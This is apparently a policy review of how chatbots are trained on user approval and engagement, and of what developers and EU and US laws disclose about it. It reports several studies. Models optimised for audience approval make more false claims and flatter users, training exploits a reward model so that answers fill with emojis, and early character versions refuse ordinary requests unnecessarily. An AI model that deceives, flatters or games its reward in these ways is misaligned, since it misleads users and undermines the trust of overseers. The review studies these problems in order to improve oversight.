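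With the second method, nine of the ten rates rose, seven of them by two percentage points or less. The most quoted result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which means about three more false posts in every hundred. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and one post gave a death toll of 80 when the reported figure was at least 78. The exception was Llama's disinformation rate on social media, which fell even though the model became slightly better at winning over readers, so pursuing an audience's approval does not always make a model less truthful.

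Some of the figures paired in the paper's abstract come from different training runs. For sales, El and Zou pair a gain of 6.3 percentage points from the first method with a 14% relative rise in false claims from the second. The first method itself raised false claims by 5.7%. The election figures likewise combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation.

It is also unclear how much of the misbehaviour came from competition. After training with the first method, 1.4% of Qwen's sales pitches contained false claims, up from 0.9%, but the pitches won almost exactly half of their contests against the original model's. The main comparison was with the original model. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's choices.

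El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so simulated customers were a reasonable guide to real ones in that task. They did not run the same check for campaign statements or social media posts, or test the models in conversations.

The choices used in training can also come from paid labellers, and the instructions they receive may matter as much as the source of the data. Nie and colleagues asked trained labellers which of two answers was more engaging, then used a model of those judgements as the main reward for their characters. Meta could have said that it did not directly reward the characters for any user's click, even though the process aimed to raise engagement. A rule about user data alone would not cover this case, so developers would also need to disclose what they ask labellers to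 prefer.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, accept that comparing two replies works well when people can judge success at once, as with a clear explanation or working code. They worry about advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the consequences may appear weeks later. A labeller or user cannot see those consequences when comparing replies and may choose the more comforting reply. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but it gives a plausible reason why the same training signal could help with code and do harm in personal advice.

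### Time spent and frequency of use

Nie and colleagues provide the fullest public account of a company tuning a chatbot for engagement, a practice that goes back at least to a 2023 study by Chai Research. After publicly launching its chatbot characters in July 2024, Meta deployed eight new versions and compared each with its predecessor in a week-long A/B test. The team measured "breadth", the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged with the product, and "depth", the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

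Seven of the eight versions raised both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The formulas give no unit for the amount of engagement, which could be messages, minutes or something else, so the results are only rough evidence about session length. The missing unit illustrates why a company should have to define a metric as well as name it.

The model's behaviour changed along with engagement. Across all 15 versions, including those before launch, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that lectured the user fell from about 25% to under 18%. The more positive tone could be a sign of flattery, but the drop in lecturing is probably welcome. The team also tracked refusals, repetition, formatting and safety, but reported no measure of users' loneliness, dependence or well-being.

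Higher engagement also had causes unrelated to how the characters talked. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, which could send images without being asked, added 2.1%, although it included other improvements. Each new version combined several changes, so most of these tests do not isolate the effect of one metric the way Han and colleagues' test did.

The team also found that training can change a model's behaviour in ways the reward does not explain. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so that the scores could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An outsider with a complete list of the rewards would not have predicted this, which is a reason to require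 disclosure of test results as well as rewards.

Research on social media gives better evidence that what people engage with can differ from what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what the user would engage with, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which list each came from.

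Posts chosen for engagement expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17). Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that the algorithm increased time on the platform, but participants did not prefer the political posts it selected. Someone who looked only at time spent would have concluded that users liked the algorithm's choices.

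Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the posts that participants said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but may have favoured posts that agreed with the reader's own views. Ranking posts by what people say they want therefore reduces some harms of engagement ranking, but may worsen another that resembles sycophancy.

The study supports disclosing engagement metrics for chatbots only by analogy. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by other people, while a chatbot writes its own answers, usually for one user. Hostility between political groups is also a less obvious risk in a private chat than flattery or dependence. The study's relevant finding for chatbots is that a measure of use can rise without a matching rise in what users say they value.

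### Return visits

Companies often treat return visits as a better sign of value than time spent, since a person who gets a useful answer quickly may leave early and come back the next day. Han and colleagues found some support for this. Among new users of Meta AI, those whose share of thumbs-up ratings was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and flattery from the chatbot could increase both thumbs-up ratings and return visits.

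Han and colleagues also warn that return visits are hard to predict from a single answer, which makes them awkward to use as a reward. A company is more likely to use them to choose between finished versions of a model.

*SAGE* (2026) describes such a case in mental health, where researchers tune the system prompt of Ash, a support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each cycle, the researchers collect conversations, generate new prompts and test up to three clinician-reviewed candidates against the current prompt. They exclude any candidate that does worse on safety or sycophancy tests. Among the rest, the main measure of success is the share of users who return the next day.

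The paper says a clinical measure such as the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, would be preferable, but many users do not complete surveys, so it uses return visits instead. It argues that these are an adequate substitute because Ash users who engaged more also improved more on the PHQ-9. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that an engagement metric can correlate with a benefit to users.

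However, the link between using Ash and recovering may exist because people who are already recovering find it easier to keep using an app. Even if using Ash does help, a new prompt could bring people back by being pleasant rather than by treating them better, which would weaken the link. A trial that randomly assigned users to different prompts and compared their symptoms would show whether the prompts that bring people back also help them recover. Until then, the sycophancy test is an important safeguard, and its content is as relevant to outsiders as the retention target.

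Anderson and colleagues point out that good support may sometimes lead a person to use a chatbot less. They want developers to offer an optional mode and judge it by later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. They admit this would be difficult, because such outcomes are rare in the data and it is hard to tell which of many replies contributed to them. Ratings and return visits are plentiful, so training tends to use them instead. Disclosure would show whether a company that sells personal support measures anything beyond use, although judging a chatbot by later outcomes would remain difficult.

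### What user signals improve

There are some strong reasons to use these signals. Users make requests that researchers do not foresee, and their behaviour can expose faults that internal tests miss. Nie and colleagues found from live conversations that their characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. They collected examples, corrected a bias towards English in the reward model and cut the error rate on a difficult test from 75% to 1.5%. Unnecessary refusals in user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% during the project.

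User behaviour can also reveal errors in a company's other measurements. Before Meta deployed version 12 of its characters, a reward model scored the new answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high rate. In the live A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and the answers had filled with emojis. The team afterwards treated a rate above 65% as a warning.

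Some improvements in such a project come from sources other than user signals. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, which the researchers attribute to labellers who marked violations and rewrote bad answers. Version 7 was worse at mathematics than the Llama model it started from, scoring 50.5% on a standard test compared with 68.0%. That loss would matter a great deal in a tutor, though it may matter little in a product for social chat.

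User behaviour is most clearly beneficial when developers use it to find faults or check a finished model. Side effects show up most clearly when developers reward predicted approval directly. However, Han and colleagues found a moderate setting that brought more hearts with a small loss of helpfulness, which they considered a healthy balance, so direct rewards need not be ruled out.

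## What developers publish now

Large AI developers publish long reports on what their models can do and how they tested them for dangerous abilities. They publish much less about how user behaviour influences training and launches, and researchers who score companies on transparency have mostly asked about other things.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2019. They wanted people to know what a model was for and to avoid using it for tasks it did badly. Their template had nine parts: basic details, intended uses, factors that might affect performance (such as the age of people in a photograph), performance metrics, evaluation data, training data, results broken down by those factors, ethical considerations, and caveats.

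"Model Cards for Model Reporting" illustrated its template with a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments. Developers train such models to match the labels in their data, so the objective is obvious, and the template had no separate field for it. "Metrics" meant measures such as error rates, since user retention didn't matter for these examples.

System cards still emphasize test results, but they have grown much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how companies document changes to their models.

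### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest count of what AI companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 criteria, called indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

Seven of the companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers and an AI agent searched public documents. The agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, which suggests even published facts can be hard to find. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct the record or disclose more.

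| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

The average overall score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Companies' behaviour changed less than this fall suggests, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made some others stricter and added 55 new ones. The set of companies also changed, and only half as many companies wrote their own reports. Some companies still became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, had disclosed the computing power and energy used in training in 2024 but did not in 2025.

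IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business. But IBM and the other two companies in the top group sell mainly to other businesses, so IBM's example is weaker evidence of what the owner of a mass-market chatbot could reveal about its users' habits.

Several indicators come close to training objectives, user feedback or launch decisions:

| Indicator | What a company must disclose | What it can leave out |
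|---|---|---|
| Model objectives | The learning objective of each training stage, or the nature of the change it makes | The weight of each reward |
| Usage data used in training | The five largest sources of data from its own products | Whether training used the conversations, the ratings or both |
| Instructions for data generation | What it tells the people who produce its five largest sources of human-made data | Instructions for smaller sources |
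| Capabilities taxonomy | The abilities it specifically optimised in post-training | Aims that are not abilities, such as user approval |
| Release stages | The stages of the model's release | The A/B test results behind the decision |
| Risk thresholds | Its thresholds for risk | Any threshold for user approval |
| Feedback mechanisms | How users can send feedback, with a summary of the main categories | Whether the feedback enters training |
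| Users of internal products | Monthly active users of its five largest products | Return rates and growth targets |

None of the 100 indicators covers reward weights, A/B test metrics or product teams' targets, so a company could in principle score 100 while keeping all three secret.

Ranking sources by volume also works poorly for reward signals. Wan and colleagues limited several indicators to the top five sources because companies had disclosed nothing when asked about every source. That is a sensible compromise for web pages and books, but clicks and ratings take up much less space than text. Even so, Meta changed its chatbot noticeably with a reaction that users gave to about one message in a thousand. A rule for reward signals would need to select them by their effect on the model.

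Companies scored poorly even on the indicators that the index includes. Those on objectives and usage data belong to a group of 34 indicators on resources, where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three points each and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Only one indicator in that group, naming the company that supplies the computing power, was met by a large majority. Disclosure of post-training objectives and usage data therefore cannot be common.

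A later study suggests that developers disclose objectives more often, but it excludes post-training and covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which the objective is nearly always to predict text. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the same indicators to 41 releases of models whose weights anyone can download. Developers had disclosed the training objective for 37 of them.

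In the study's 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the disclosure score fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta's total score rose from six for Llama 2 to eight for Llama 3.1, even though it lost the point for usage data in training. Ul Islam and Zaman caution that such a loss means only that the later documents no longer meet the criterion, not that the company withdrew the earlier ones. A rule requiring developers to repeat or update each item at every release would prevent these gaps.

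Companies seem to disclose more when asked directly. After seeing their draft scores, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Some of that rise may reflect better explanations of facts that were already public. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest American developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a company will tend to answer the questions it least minds answering, and an index that awards one point per question gives it no special reason to reveal how it uses engagement metrics.

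### Changes after release

A disclosure made at launch loses value if the company later changes the model without saying so. Abraham and Bucknall define a "silent update" as a change that materially affects what users experience, made without public disclosure tying it to a named version and date. The change may be to the model or to the software around it, such as the system prompt, a safety filter or a router.

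One study scored nine developers that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total. The questions cover version names, change logs, the retirement of old versions and the link between safety tests and the product on sale. The average score was 16.4, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. The study also examined seven companies that host other developers' models.

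| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Keep release notes or a change log | 8 of 9 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Document changes in behaviour by version | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both figures) |
| Flag changes relevant to safety in those notes | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact version tested in the safety report | 1 of 9, in part |
| Let outsiders confirm that the version on sale is the one tested | 0 of 9 |
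| State which exact version runs in the consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Outside developers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not state which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to naming the tested version, but some of its results on dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

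The last row of the table matters most for user feedback, because ordinary users use a model through the chatbot. If a developer published a good sycophancy score at launch and retrained the model on thumbs-up clicks a month later, outsiders would have no way to know that the score no longer described the chatbot.

The scorecard measures documentation, so it cannot show how often companies make silent changes. One researcher scored all the companies, and the other then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. This is less reliable than having both rate the companies independently. The counts of zero are more reliable than the totals because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

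The practices of two hosting companies suggest that better documentation is possible. Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash, a code calculated from the contents of its files. Anyone who records the hash during a test can later check whether the company is still serving identical files. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs a model, which can affect the model's answers.

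Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague legal terms such as "material change":

- A capability trigger requires a full new evaluation if test scores or refusals shift past a set threshold, or if a new dangerous ability appears.
- A drift trigger requires updated documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount.
- A component trigger requires a log entry within a fixed time if the developer changes a part such as the system prompt, safety filter or router.

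The thresholds in the proposal are only illustrations, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how much they affect what a developer would have to report. The update's new system prompt would have set off the component trigger, but its new thumbs-up reward would not have, because the listed components are parts of the deployed system rather than of training. OpenAI would have had to report the resulting flattery only if the prompts for the other two triggers could detect it. The researchers acknowledge that a developer could also tune its model to a known set of prompts, and they suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some private.

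Six of the nine developers also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage independent testing. The researchers therefore want legal protection for people who test models in good faith and in the public interest.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI now documents some changes far better than it did in April 2025. When it updated two smaller models this autumn, it published a separate system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). One section reports how the models perform in cases that users had flagged, so OpenAI is using that feedback for testing. It has also dated and explained its corrections to the card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September.

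The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is much less informative. It mentions diverse datasets, filters that reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, but it does not mention users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published ten weeks earlier, listed information that users provide or generate among the training data.

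OpenAI still trained on user interactions, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained the model on users' interactions with that model, which was not yet on the market. It ticked "Yes" for interactions with its other products, and named ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Someone who read only the system card's training section would miss this, and the first answer on the form is misleading on its own.

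| Item | Training section of the system card | Summary of training content |
|---|---|---|
| User signals | None named | "Interactions" with products such as ChatGPT and Codex; no mention of ratings or choices between answers |
| Reward weights | None given | None given |
| A/B test metrics | None named | None named |
| Release threshold | None stated; the card's overview gives one for cybersecurity | None stated |
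| Product team targets | None stated | None stated |

"Interactions" could mean the text of conversations, clicks on thumbs-up buttons, or both. OpenAI had been more specific about the signals that trained the GPT-5 router.

The threshold in the card's overview concerns dangerous abilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts models by what they could do in areas such as cyberattacks, and a higher level requires stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, that both new models reached the same level. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the "High" level for improving AI itself. Outsiders can use such thresholds to hold a company to its commitments on catastrophic risks, but not to learn what it would do if users preferred a version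 that its own testers thought too flattering.

Anthropic and Google also report their safety tests in detail. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic compares Claude Opus 4.7 with earlier Opus models, and that Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how refusals and safety results have changed since Gemini 3 Pro. In the 2025 index, Anthropic met almost every criterion that OpenAI met and several more. It scored at most three out of 34 points for the resources used to build its model, so most of its lead over OpenAI must come from other subjects.

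### Behaviour specifications

A published behaviour specification gives outsiders a standard for judging a model. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, critics could point to a rule in the company's Model Spec that it broke, instead of arguing about taste. Anthropic similarly writes in its constitution for Claude that the model should not encourage engagement or reliance that is against a person's genuine interest.

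Neither document states what the training rewards. If a model flatters users despite its specification, the cause may be a reward that favours flattery, a gap in the training examples or a badly written system prompt. Readers can tell from the specification that the flattery is a fault, but the remedy depends on the cause.

A company can also improve its transparency score by publishing a specification that reveals nothing about rewards. Wan and colleagues give one point for disclosing which behaviours a model should avoid and another for disclosing the desired style of its responses, and a good specification could earn both.

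OpenAI gives a fuller account of how GPT-6 Astra should treat users under 18. The Model Spec sets out the principles, and the company's safety policies turn them into stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that OpenAI built these rules into post-training and that the model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in all six test categories. Parents and regulators can therefore compare the intended behavior with the test results.

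This is a good model for disclosure about sycophancy, but OpenAI chose especially difficult conversations for the tests, so the scores do not show how often problems occur in ordinary use. The account also leaves out any competing rewards. A rule against emotional reliance might have less effect if the same training rewarded answers that lonely users liked.

### Metrics that companies choose to publish

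In October 2025, OpenAI published mental health figures that no outsider could have produced, including an estimate of how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also reported how often its models' answers in conversations with such signs matched the behaviour it wanted.

Three former federal officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025) a week later, objected that OpenAI had chosen its own measures without explaining why it included psychosis and self-harm but left out problems such as substance abuse. OpenAI also had not described in detail how it identified the conversations, or promised to update the figures regularly. It had warned that later figures might not be comparable, so if the rate fell the next year, outsiders could not tell whether users were better off or the company had changed its definition.

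The figures are still useful despite this objection. They gave the public a first idea of the scale of the problem, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to publish them. But to judge the chatbot's effect on users, outsiders would also need to know whether distress rises with heavier use or differs between model versions.

Georgetown Law asks for several disclosures of this kind, including research on whether longer sessions make answers more sycophantic, and the results of sycophancy tests before each release. It also asks what percentage of training data rewards agreement or flattery. That would be hard to answer accurately, because a preference for flattery can emerge from users' clicks, as it did at Meta, even when no data is labelled as rewarding it. It would be more practical to test whether the reward model scores a flattering answer above a frank one.

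OpenAI (2026) introduced a more regular series, called Signals, and promised to update it quarterly. The published measures include each age group's share of ChatGPT messages, the ranking of countries by messages per person, and the split between work and other uses. The regular schedule answers part of the criticism from Georgetown, though OpenAI still chooses what to measure.

The launch report describes no measure of session length or return visits, and does not specify which usage data influence training or launches. Shares of messages don't show how much people use the product, because each age group's share would stay the same if every user sent twice as many messages. Signals also excludes people who have told OpenAI they are under 18, which protects their privacy but leaves out the group whose dependence on chatbots most worries the state attorneys general.

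Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold return rates for adults. For Signals, OpenAI publishes only totals and averages for large groups, and adds a small amount of random noise so that nobody can identify an individual from the data. The same methods would work for the share of adults who return each day.

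## What AI laws and bills require

No major AI law in the EU or the United States yet requires a developer to publish its reward signals, their weights, the metrics it uses to decide launches or the targets of its product teams. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it requires developers of large models to record what each model is designed to optimise for, but they need only show the record to regulators who ask. American laws mostly deal with catastrophic risks, training data or the treatment of children. Several states ban features that prolong use but don't require companies to report the metrics that led them to build those features.

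### What the EU AI Act asks developers to record

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets a rough threshold of 10²³ computing operations in training. The models behind all the well-known chatbots far exceed it. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, and the Act's *Annex XI* lists what it must include. One item covers the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, "what the model is designed to optimise for", and how relevant the various "parameters" are.

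On a natural reading, this includes reward signals. If a developer rewards predicted thumbs-up clicks, its model is designed partly to get them. It is less clear whether reward weights are included, because the Annex does not define "parameters". A few lines earlier it uses the word for the numbers inside a trained model, but nobody could explain the relevance of each of those billions of numbers. The Digital Services Act uses "main parameters" for the criteria that decide which posts a user sees. If the AI Act uses the word in that sense, a reward weight is a good example of a parameter. Developers also have some discretion, since they must supply each item "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" and this one only "as applicable".

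The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its reach or harms could significantly affect the EU market. Developers of such models must also document their evaluations, including the metrics and results, and their measures for alignment and fine-tuning.

The Annex applies less clearly to launch metrics. OpenAI chose the HH version of GPT-4o from several candidates after an A/B test. A regulator could call that a key design choice, but a developer could answer that it made the choice after training ended. The Annex does not cover a product team's goal of raising daily use.

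### The Model Documentation Form

Most developers will meet these duties through the EU's Code of Practice, voluntary commitments that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both must find another way to show that their documentation is adequate.

The Code's *Model Documentation Form* turns the Annex's requirements into fields with suggested answer lengths. The field on the training process repeats the phrase about what the model is designed to optimise for and has a recommended length of 400 words. Its sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and is then "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences" to align it with human values and make it more useful.

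A developer that had trained heavily on thumbs-up clicks could copy that sample almost unchanged, since a click is a human preference. The sample does not identify whose preferences the developer used, how much weight they had relative to other rewards, or whether they predicted return visits. A list of ten reward signals, with their weights, scales and the rule for combining them, would fit easily into 400 words. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could therefore get much better answers by replacing the sample with a more specific one.

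The form also marks who may see each answer:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process, including what the model optimises for | On request | On request, through the AI Office | No |
| Reasons for key design choices in training | On request | On request, through the AI Office | No |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | On request | On request, through the AI Office | No |
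| Whether training used user data (a tick-box) | On request | On request, through the AI Office | Yes, without asking |
| Intended or prohibited uses | On request | On request, through the AI Office | Yes, without asking |

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's task at the time. The answers are subject to the Act's rules on confidentiality and trade secrets. The AI Office therefore cannot simply collect every developer's answer and publish a comparison.

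The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* separately lists what developers must tell companies that build products on their models. The list includes the types and sources of training data but not what the model optimises for, so a firm that licenses a model for a tutoring app has no right under the Act to learn whether the developer trained it for users' approval. The public receives only a summary of the training content. In its summary, OpenAI ticked "Yes" for interactions with ChatGPT and Codex.

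Developers of open-source models need not keep the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025, which would include the original GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the last exception, the Commission treats a company that fine-tunes another developer's model as a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on user feedback normally takes far less. A start-up could therefore train an open model to maximise return visits, sell it as a companion and never have to document that aim. This is probably the most serious gap for companion apps, many of which can be built cheaply on other companies' models.

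The Act handles updates better than a rule tied to launches would. The Commission says developers must keep the documentation current throughout a model's life. If a developer adds a reward for thumbs-up ratings between launches, the documentation should therefore include it, although no outsider would know that the documentation had changed.

### Intended behaviour and system prompts

Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must also prepare a Model Report for each model with systemic risk and give it to the AI Office. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, lists what the Model Report must contain about the model's intended behaviour: the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt.

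The Code doesn't specify how detailed these descriptions must be. GovAI's report argues that they exist to help the AI Office judge whether a developer has dealt with systemic risks, so they need to cover only behaviour that significantly affects those risks. Developers might then not have to describe flattery. The Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but the term mainly refers to strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. A developer could plausibly argue that this doesn't include a chatbot praising bad business plans.

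System prompts are more promising. The report concludes that signatories must supply the prompts for all of their own products that use the model, including websites and apps. On this reading, xAI would have to show the AI Office the instructions that told its character Ani to be jealous, and OpenAI would have had to supply the prompt released with the April 2025 update, neither of which would have appeared in a list of reward signals.

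### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

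Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports that the letters went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. If that description is complete, the AI Office has not yet used its new powers to ask what models optimise for.

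The EU AI Office may struggle to check any answers it receives. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Office's new enforcement team has 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter more than its own staff because much of the public record on ChatGPT came from employees.

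In July the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the eight main changes, none of which alters what developers must document about their models.

One of the changes does give the AI Office a way to obtain launch metrics. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, a description that fits ChatGPT. The Office may inspect a company's offices in the EU, copy internal data, question staff and order the company to explain its system. A company can decline an informal "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. If it defies a binding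 decision, it faces daily penalties.

Officials could use these powers to examine A/B test results and retention dashboards, but only to check for a breach of the Act. The most relevant rule is the Act's ban on AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Officials investigating a chatbot under that ban would have good reason to ask which metrics the company was trying to raise. They would first need grounds for suspicion, which would presumably have to come from users, researchers or insiders.

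### American laws on catastrophic risk and training data

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the best-known American transparency law for advanced AI. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

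SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Mental health crises in separate conversations would not qualify, however many there were. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 without mentioning user feedback.

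New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and applies from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also does not cover reward signals, A/B tests or product targets.

AB 2013, another California law in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering user feedback because it concerns training data. Developers of generative AI must post a summary of the datasets they used in training, and the law counts fine-tuning as training. The summary must therefore include any set of thumbs-up clicks or choices between answers used in fine-tuning. It must also describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, which is the closest any American law comes to requiring disclosure of a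 training objective. Developers must update the summary when retraining or fine-tuning materially changes how the system performs.

AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary", so a company could write that it used interactions with its products to make them more helpful. That would not show whether the reward weight was 0.1 or 0.3, a difference that mattered a great deal in Meta's test. The law also sets no penalty of its own, and xAI has challenged it in court.

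### Companion chatbots: bans and reporting duties

Most of the recent state AI laws concern companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed such laws by September. Those in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

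The only disclosure that all twelve require is a notice that the user is talking to an AI. All twelve also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and some make companies post it online. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against features that maximise engagement, such as points or rewards for continuing to chat. Tobey and colleagues do not describe any of the twelve as requiring companies to report a training objective or an engagement metric.

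If a state bans rewards for long sessions, a company has to remove them, but officials still don't learn whether it trains the model itself to prolong conversations. Officials would learn about that goal if the state required a report on session length, but the company could keep pursuing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) tracks restrictions on engagement features separately from reporting duties, across nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, restricts optimising for engagement but doesn't require transparency reporting.

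#### California's SB 243 and SB 1119

California has the most developed reporting duties. SB 243 took effect in January 2026, with some duties phased in by July 2027, and requires chatbot operators to send annual reports to the state, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) explains. The reports go to the Office of Suicide Prevention and must include how often the chatbot referred users to crisis services. The law shows that a state can require operators to collect and report internal data about conversations, and the same mechanism could be used for return rates or average session length. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*.

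From July 2027, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, replaces SB 243's rules for children. The text (CalMatters, 2026) combines limits on the product with checks by outsiders. By default, a child may chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging emotional reliance or flattering a child excessively.

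Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and document its tests. An independent auditor must check the company's compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor can see all documents reasonably necessary for the audit. The company sends a summary of the findings to the Attorney General and posts a shorter one online. The Attorney General can obtain the full report for cause, with trade secrets removed, and must keep it confidential.

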